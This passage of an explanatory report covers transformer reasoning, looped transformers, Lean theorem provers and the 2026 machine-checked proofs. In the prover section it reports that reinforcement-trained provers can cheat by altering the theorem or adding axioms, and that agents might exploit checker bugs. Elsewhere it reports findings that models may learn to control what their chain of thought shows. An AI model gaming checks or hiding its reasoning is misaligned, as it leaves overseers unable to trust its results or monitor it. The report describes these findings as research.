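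- In composition, the lower layers find the person in the middle (Michelle), and the upper layers then look up the second fact (her birth year). The upper layers therefore need their own copy of that second fact. Training gives the network a reason to make the copy only for facts that serve as the second step in some training conclusion. The held-out facts never do, so they are missing from the upper layers.
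- In comparison, the lower layers look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only compare them. One copy of each fact is enough, and the held-out facts are stored in the same place as the others.

The number of facts to store may also explain why generalisation happens at all, and why it happens late. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 conclusions. The general solution stores at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, but takes longer to form. Weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training, in the long run favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay sped up the change to the general solution.

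With 18 conclusions per fact instead of 7.2, the transformer reached 96.7% on new conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding individuals at the same ratio made no difference, and a larger network only sped up training.

### Sharing weights across layers

If the upper and lower layers had the same weights, one copy of each fact would serve both steps. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four. The transformer then began to answer questions about held-out facts, though much later than it learned to answer the other questions.

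Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea more thoroughly on data of the same size. Their looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer sends its input through the same four layers several times. With one round, which makes it an ordinary transformer, it failed completely on the held-out facts. With two rounds it learned to combine these facts after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four rounds after about 2,000. An ordinary transformer with eight separate layers, which does as much computation as the two-round version, stayed at zero accuracy on them. It found the person in the middle even for held-out facts but failed at the second step, as the explanation from the layers predicts.

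Looped transformers can also run for more rounds after training than during it. Kohli and colleagues found that extra rounds let their networks answer questions with longer chains than any in their training data. But too many rounds made the predictions worse, which limited the networks on very long chains. CTPs, which did well on long chains of family relations, also apply one set of weights at every depth.

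Some language models now use this design. In a September 2026 article on looped transformers, Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 transformer blocks twice. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's model Astra uses the method in part of its architecture, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, any looping in these models has at most doubled the number of dependent operations they can perform per written token, and that number is still fixed.

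### Writing proofs on CLUTRR

In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020), Gontier, Reddy and colleagues ran an early test of whether written proofs help. They trained small transformers, with 2.5 to 3.5 million parameters, on 300,000 family stories from CLUTRR with two, four or six facts, and tested them on stories with two to ten facts. Some transformers had to write a proof before the answer, while another answered directly. The proofs ran either forwards from the facts or backwards from the answer, and included either only the necessary steps or every relation that could be derived along the way.

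On stories written in simple template sentences, most of the transformers could handle three and five facts, which they had never trained on, but none could reliably handle more than six. The transformer that answered directly, without writing a proof, tended to do best, largely because the others seldom wrote valid proofs for story lengths missing from training. Forward proofs were easier to write, but backward proofs led to more correct answers. A backward proof states the answer in its first step, so the transformer can get the answer right even if the rest of the proof is wrong.

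Gontier and colleagues then supplied the correct proof and asked only for the answer. Accuracy rose, but it still fell as the stories grew longer. The answer was in the text, but the transformers could not reliably copy it from an unfamiliar position, so part of the failure was unrelated to logic. It resembles the failures that RASP-L predicts, in which a network ties an operation to positions it saw in training and cannot apply it elsewhere. The experiment explains why written steps can fail, but it used tiny networks from 2020, so it doesn't show what large models can do.

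### Broad problems and deep problems

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, repeated the comparison with much larger models and with proofs in Lean. Their dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "if". They fine-tuned language models from three families, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to judge whether each statement is true. One version of each model learned to write a proof before the verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. Both trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

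The title compares sets of problems to loaves of bread. A set is broad if it contains many different statements of a given size, and deep if the proofs take many steps. The round loaf stands for broad, shallow sets, and the long loaf for narrow, deep ones.

| Set of problems | Shape | Version that usually did better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broad | Proof first |
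| Statements that use only "if" | Broad | Proof first |
| Whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrow | Verdict only |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow and very deep | Verdict only, by up to 50 points |

The last result is surprising, because written steps should help most when there are many steps. In a pigeonhole problem, the question is whether two pigeons have to share a hole when the number of holes is limited. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long. The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong judgments, but they increasingly failed to finish.

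On both narrow sets, the answer is easier to find than the proof. To check "if p, then q or r or p", a transformer only has to find p in the list, which takes a single look-up however long the list is. Standard algorithms can quickly determine whether every pigeon can have its own hole, because this is a matching problem, even though a step-by-step logical proof may be enormous. This may explain part of the reversal, and it suggests that written steps help when they are the shortest method of finding the answer and hurt when they force a model to use a longer one.

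Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simpler task, in which a network learns which symbols precede which others in separate chains. They could analyse that task mathematically, but do not claim that the same mechanism explains the results on PITA.

The proofs in PITA came from a fixed search procedure and included its dead ends, whereas reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning develop their own procedures, which can be shorter. The scores also count only the final verdict. When Tong and colleagues checked the written proofs with Lean, some correct verdicts came with invalid proofs, as also happened when Chen and colleagues rewarded only answers.

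### Does reliable generalisation require exactness?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, propose a single criterion for all such failures. They argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data, and that a fitted approximation, however accurate, doesn't meet this condition. For example, they trained networks with 12 hidden units to compute x². Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The error can't reach zero, because the output of these networks consists of straight segments and the target is a curve. Beyond the training range, the last segment continues in a straight line and the error grows without limit.

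The criterion classifies systems differently from the usual division into neural and symbolic ones. ∂ILP passes because it produces an explicit program, although it searches for that program by gradient descent. Logic Tensor Networks fail because they still use a fitted approximation when they answer. A system made of several parts inherits the limits of every fitted part used to compute its answer, and anyone can apply this rule by inspecting a design before training. In DeepProbLog, for example, the addition is exact but the digit reader is fitted, so sums can still come out wrong.

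However, the criterion is too strong to be a general law for logic. Logical statements are true or false, so a network can round its result after each step. Rounding 0.9 to 1 for true, or 0.1 to 0 for false, removes the error before it can compound. CLUTRR has about 20 kinds of relation, so there are at most about 400 ways to combine two of them. A trained network that got all 400 right and rounded each result could follow a chain of any length without error.

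Rocha and colleagues could reply that such a network has the same structure as the rules because it computes the same table. But then it is hard to tell whether a trained network meets the criterion without testing whether it gives the right answers, which the criterion was supposed to predict. Meeting the criterion also doesn't guarantee success, since on harder tasks training often fails to find the exact rules that ∂ILP can express.

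### What models solve without written steps

Language models can now do a good deal of reasoning before they write anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write intermediate steps. It rated each question's difficulty by how long a person typically needs to answer it. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models get right half the time has doubled about once a year since 2019. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, so the figure for the best current models is probably higher than three minutes.

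OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without written steps improves as it gets better at predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Some changes to the architecture improve this ability too. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence for the same link with text prediction.

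Pachocki says the depth of computation has at most doubled since GPT-4. If so, the steady growth of this ability can't come mainly from extra layers. Models may instead be making better use of the layers they have, for example by combining facts in parallel or by storing conclusions that earlier models had to work out. Both are consistent with the theorems, which limit what a fixed number of layers can do on problems of unlimited length but rule out little on questions that take a person three minutes.

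Errors are also harder to find when a model reasons without written steps, because there is no proof to check line by line. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. It expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

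## What do machine-checked AI proofs show about reliable reasoning?

A proof checker finds the mistakes in a language-model prover's proofs, whereas a reader has to find them when a model reasons in ordinary prose. In the autumn of 2026, such systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, even though their models still write many wrong proofs.

### How a language-model prover finds a proof

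Mathematicians use Lean more than any other proof checker. An example on the website of Lean defines the factorial, written n!, by two rules: 0! is 1, and (n + 1)! is (n + 1) × n!. It then states that every factorial is positive:

∀ n, 0 < n !

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and n is a natural number, which in Lean can be 0. A model that receives this statement might make four attempts:

1. It cites a library theorem called factorial_always_positive. No such theorem exists, so Lean rejects the proof.
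2. It calls a command for linear arithmetic. That command has no information about factorials, and Lean reports that the goal is still unproved.
3. It starts a proof by induction but covers only the case n = 0. Lean reports a missing case.
4. It writes `intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]`, and Lean accepts the proof.

In the accepted proof, `intro n` takes an arbitrary number and `induction n` splits the goal into two parts, proving that 0! is positive and proving that (n + 1)! is positive whenever n! is. The command `grind` then searches for a proof of each part, using the definition of the factorial. Both parts are easy to prove because 0! is 1 and (n + 1) × n! is a product of two positive numbers.

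Real provers fail in similar ways. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues found in *MathAdv* (2026) that the provers' failed proofs contain unfinished arguments, unsuitable commands, invented theorem names and commands repeated without progress.

A command such as `grind` is a large program and may contain bugs, but those bugs can't make a false theorem pass, because every command has to produce a complete proof in elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step.

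Accepted proofs also serve as training data. Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes this loop for an open model with 560 billion parameters:

1. The model translates a mathematical problem from English into a Lean statement. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, and another model judges whether it kept the meaning.
2. The model writes several complete proofs, and the system keeps those that Lean accepts.
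3. If all of them fail, the model reads Lean's error messages and revises its best attempt.
4. If that fails too, the model writes a sketch, which proves the theorem from several smaller statements (lemmas) whose own proofs are still blank. It then tries to fill in each blank.
5. The team trains the model on the successful attempts and starts again with the improved model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for proofs that pass.

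A model trained this way can learn to cheat, for example by altering the theorem it was supposed to prove or by adding a claim as a new axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. The LongCat team therefore wrote a program that compares each finished proof with the original statement.

### From single steps to whole proofs

Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, trace language-model provers to GPT-f, a 2020 system from OpenAI. GPT-f proposed one proof step at a time, while a search program decided which unfinished proofs to extend. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also searched step by step, but it improved through reinforcement learning on its own attempts in Lean. AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

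Many provers from 2025 write a whole proof at once. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to split a theorem into subgoals, and Goedel-Prover-V2 learned to correct its own failed proofs. Others generate their own practice problems. In STP, one model invents theorems slightly harder than those the prover can already prove, and the prover trains on them.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses self-play mathematically. It treats theorems as points in a network and connects two theorems if every prover of a given type finds them about equally hard. If the network is well connected, the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially with the number of training rounds. But this growth may mean little, because in practice the model that invents theorems tends to produce longer and more complicated statements, such as ever more elaborate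 arithmetic, instead of deeper ones.

By 2026, the strongest systems were often agents, in which a general language model edits a proof, runs the checker and searches the library as often as it needs. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such agent, the Aleph prover, solves 99.4% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university competition, at an average of $68 per problem. The paper's own agent, using a GPT-6 model, solved all 488 olympiad-level problems in miniF2F for an average of 17 cents each. LongCat-Flash-Prover, also from 2026, had solved 41.5% of PutnamBench with up to 220 attempts per problem.

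### Why checking makes an unreliable model reliable

Suppose a model proves a theorem in 0.5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the model has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof. The checker identifies which attempts succeeded. Without it, someone would have to read through the 1,000 attempts to find the five or so correct proofs.

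Checking also stops errors from compounding along a proof. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas and the model gets each one right half the time. It then writes all ten correctly in a single attempt only once in 1,024 tries. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model can keep the correct ones and retry the others. Each lemma takes two attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about 20 attempts at single lemmas.

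A system like this may fail to find a proof, but it won't present a false theorem as proved as long as the checker works correctly.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. A success rate of 0.5% across many theorems could mean that the model proves half of them in 1% of its attempts and never proves the other half. After 1,000 attempts, it would have proved about 50% of the theorems, instead of the 99.3% expected if attempts were independent. Checking proofs doesn't help if the model never comes up with the idea a proof needs. Yuan and colleagues let two models revise their proofs for up to three rounds after seeing Lean's error messages. Both improved, mostly by fixing small errors in the code. The proofs that still failed tended to leave goals unproved or misapply a theorem.

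### The proofs of autumn 2026

The first large success of the autumn came in September, when one of Anthropic's internal models wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by translating the human proof from a 1995 account (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the model produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Hales led the formalisation of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which took people about 20 years of work. Translating a known proof requires long and exact deduction, but the main ideas are already there.

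Other results were new. On 6 October, OpenAI released an internal model's solutions to hundreds of open problems, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those given by today's standard method. Later that month, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and translated the proof into Lean. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

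On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, apart from a known series of trivial ones. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge published only a four-page note and the Lean code, not a conventional paper. The code runs to 17 million lines, about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

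The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already presented a formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.
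- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) also found, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The same code proves the corresponding statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions.

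Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel and elsewhere. Some people feared that a prover would exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner has seen agents try this only when someone asked them to. He responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

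### What these proofs refute

Errors compound over long deductions, so writing 17 million correct lines in a row is practically impossible. Older scepticism relied on this problem. Claude did not have to write them without error, because Lean rejected the wrong lines and Claude could replace them. The proof shows that a gradient-trained model can supply the steps of an extremely long valid deduction when an exact program filters its output.

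The proofs also show that language models can do more than repeat deductions they have seen. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the training data contained no correct proof. A model might still have combined known techniques, but most human proofs arise that way too, and tests of systematic generalisation measure the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways.

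However, these proofs were selected from many attempts, so we can't tell from them how often a model succeeds. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems on these figures. That is a remarkable rate for open problems that had defeated specialists, but the model is less reliable than the word "proof" might suggest.

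The results also apply to whole systems rather than to the model alone. The Riemann proof came from a model, a checker and an experienced mathematician working together, and the available record doesn't show what each contributed.

A valid proof can also be hard to follow. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood hardly any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found much of its proof unclear. Lean can certify a proof that no person has yet understood, which helps establish whether the theorem is true but not why.

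### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A proof checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal statement's conditions. It does not check whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

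That mistake would soon be noticed, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is true but easier than intended is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalises a theorem about numbers above 5 and accidentally adds the condition that they are below 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and a prover could prove it at once.

Some errors of this kind come from incomplete work. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem.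 Even so, the checked part of the release has held up better than the rest. The three papers OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

Short statements are easier to check than long ones. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which AI wrote and no person is known to have checked carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. This argument relies on mathematicians already believing the theorem, so it is much weaker for a new one.

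### Altering a familiar theorem

If a prover has learned to reason about a theorem's content, it should also be able to prove the theorem when it is stated in different words. To test this, Yuan and colleagues built *MathAdv*, a set of 321 university-level problems from 13 areas of mathematics, most of them stated in Lean. For 30 problems, experts wrote a second version that looks different but relies on the same mathematics. One original problem is to prove that all weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle. The second version is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing those points.

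The table counts the problems for which a prover solved only one of the two versions.

| Prover | Solved only the original | Solved only the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with search | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |

Almost every prover did better on the originals, but the numbers are small. If wording made no difference, a split of six to nothing in one direction or the other would still occur about 3% of the time for any one prover, and 14 were tested. The provers also worked on the same 30 problems, so their results aren't independent evidence. The second versions are not always pure rewordings either. In the triangle problem, the second version also requires knowing or proving that weighted averages form the smallest convex set.

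*MathAdv* gives stronger evidence that knowing mathematics and writing valid Lean are different skills. GPT-5.4 answered 64.2% of questions that ask only for a result and 82.9% of multiple-choice questions about which theorem to use, but it proved only 10.6% of the Lean theorems. An early version of Goedel-Prover also proved 10.6%, although it answered only 4.9% of the questions about results and did about as well as random guessing on the five-option multiple-choice questions. Goedel-Prover-V2 had the highest overall score on the Lean theorems, at 21.9%, and no system proved any theorem in topology.

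Newer models have overtaken the ones that produced these scores. When GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could search the library and rerun Lean, it proved 21 theorems that it had failed to prove alone. Most of these proofs were short, and only seven chained together three or more intermediate results.

An earlier benchmark, *Ineq-Comp* (2025), tested whether provers can combine theorems. It joins or rewrites elementary inequalities. For example, x² + y² ≥ 2xy and a² + b² ≥ 2ab can be added to give one inequality with four variables. A person who can prove the parts would find the combined inequality hardly any harder, but most provers of the time did much worse on the combined problems, even when the prompt contained proofs of the parts. They were small models from early 2025, so the systems of late 2026 may not fail in the same way. Proofs of famous conjectures don't show whether newer systems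 are more reliable, because a system can solve one very hard problem after many attempts and still be erratic on slight variations of an easy one. A fair test would measure current systems' success per attempt on matched pairs of problems.

### Does extra knowledge help?

If a prover fails because it lacks relevant facts, supplying them should help. To test this, Nabi and colleagues built a knowledge graph of 364 fundamental theorems and definitions from Mathlib, with 9,434 links such as "generalises" or "is analogous to". They gave five models either no extra information, relevant parts of the graph, library search results, or both the graph and the search results. Each model had up to 32 attempts at every miniF2F problem and saw Lean's error messages after each failure.

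Two of the models are the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Goedel-Prover-V2. Both are Alibaba's general model Qwen3 trained further on Lean proofs, so each has a direct counterpart without that training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No extra information | Knowledge graph | Library search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, small | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
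| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 42.0 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3, large | 12.7 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 9.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large | 48.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 42.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

Training on Lean proofs added 33 to 38 points under every condition, while extra information never added more than three and sometimes lowered the score. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that hints in plain English helped general models but made specialised provers worse. For these models, training on proofs matters far more than being given relevant facts. The test is less informative about knowledge in general, because the graph covers only fundamentals and the library search matched theorems by name rather than meaning.

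The extra information did change which problems the models solved. Nabi and colleagues also compared 32 attempts without extra information to eight attempts under each of the four conditions. Every model solved more problems with the mixed attempts, from five more for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27 more for the small Goedel-Prover-V2. This is consistent with varied prompts making the attempts less alike, and so less likely to fail together.

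### Translating English for an exact solver

Most reasoning problems are not written in Lean. In 2023, Logic-LM and LINC introduced a method for questions in ordinary English, in which a language model translates the text into logical formulas and a solver works out what follows from them. The deduction is exact, so any error has to come from the translation.

Suppose a text says that people who complete the safety course may use the laboratory, and that Dana has signed up for it. If the model writes completed(dana), the solver validly derives that Dana may use the laboratory, but from a premise the text doesn't support. The model might also write mayUse(dana) directly as a fact, which skips the reasoning.

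*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch both errors. Before a fact reaches the solver, the system checks whether the text supports it. It also rejects any proposed fact that only a rule should be able to establish, such as mayUse(dana). The model translates each question twice, and the system gives no answer if the two versions lead to different results.

The test used 240 legal questions that require chains of two to four rules. In some, one link in the chain is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The table gives the percentage answered correctly, counting unanswered questions as errors.

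| System | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with chain of thought | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| Language model given the relevant rules | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Logic-LM | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| Translation and solver, no further checks | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| CPUNeSy | 97.1 | 98.3 |

The language models often overlooked the missing link, as if they recognised the usual shape of the argument and filled the gap themselves, which an exact solver can't do. Nearly all of the improvement came from the solver. The further checks slightly lowered the score, but with them CPUNeSy gave no wrong answers on this test. It answered 233 of the 240 questions correctly and declined the other seven.

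Real contracts were harder. On ContractNLI, a set of questions about contract terms, a language model with chain of thought scored about 80%, while Logic-LM scored zero and LINC 16% or less. Scores this far below guessing suggest that the solver usually couldn't use the translations. Logic-LM and LINC were designed for short logic puzzles, and Li and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so the gap may exaggerate the two systems' weakness. CPUNeSy scored 81.4% with one language model as translator. With DeepSeek as translator, it scored 70.9% because it left many questions unanswered.

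Checking the translations against the source text caught only some of the errors. With DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers remained after both translations were required to agree. The check against the text removed 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. It relies on a language model, which can misread a sentence in the same way the translator did.

Repeated attempts at a proof help a Lean prover because the kernel checks each one. No program can check exactly whether a formula means the same as an English sentence, so two translations can share the same misreading. Li and colleagues saw this in the legal test when they changed the model that did the translating. With Moonshot's K3, the model in the table, most errors were random slips that differed between attempts, and CPUNeSy beat the best result from the language model alone by about nine points. DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 tended to repeat their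 mistakes, and with either of them CPUNeSy did 7.9 points worse than the same model without a solver.
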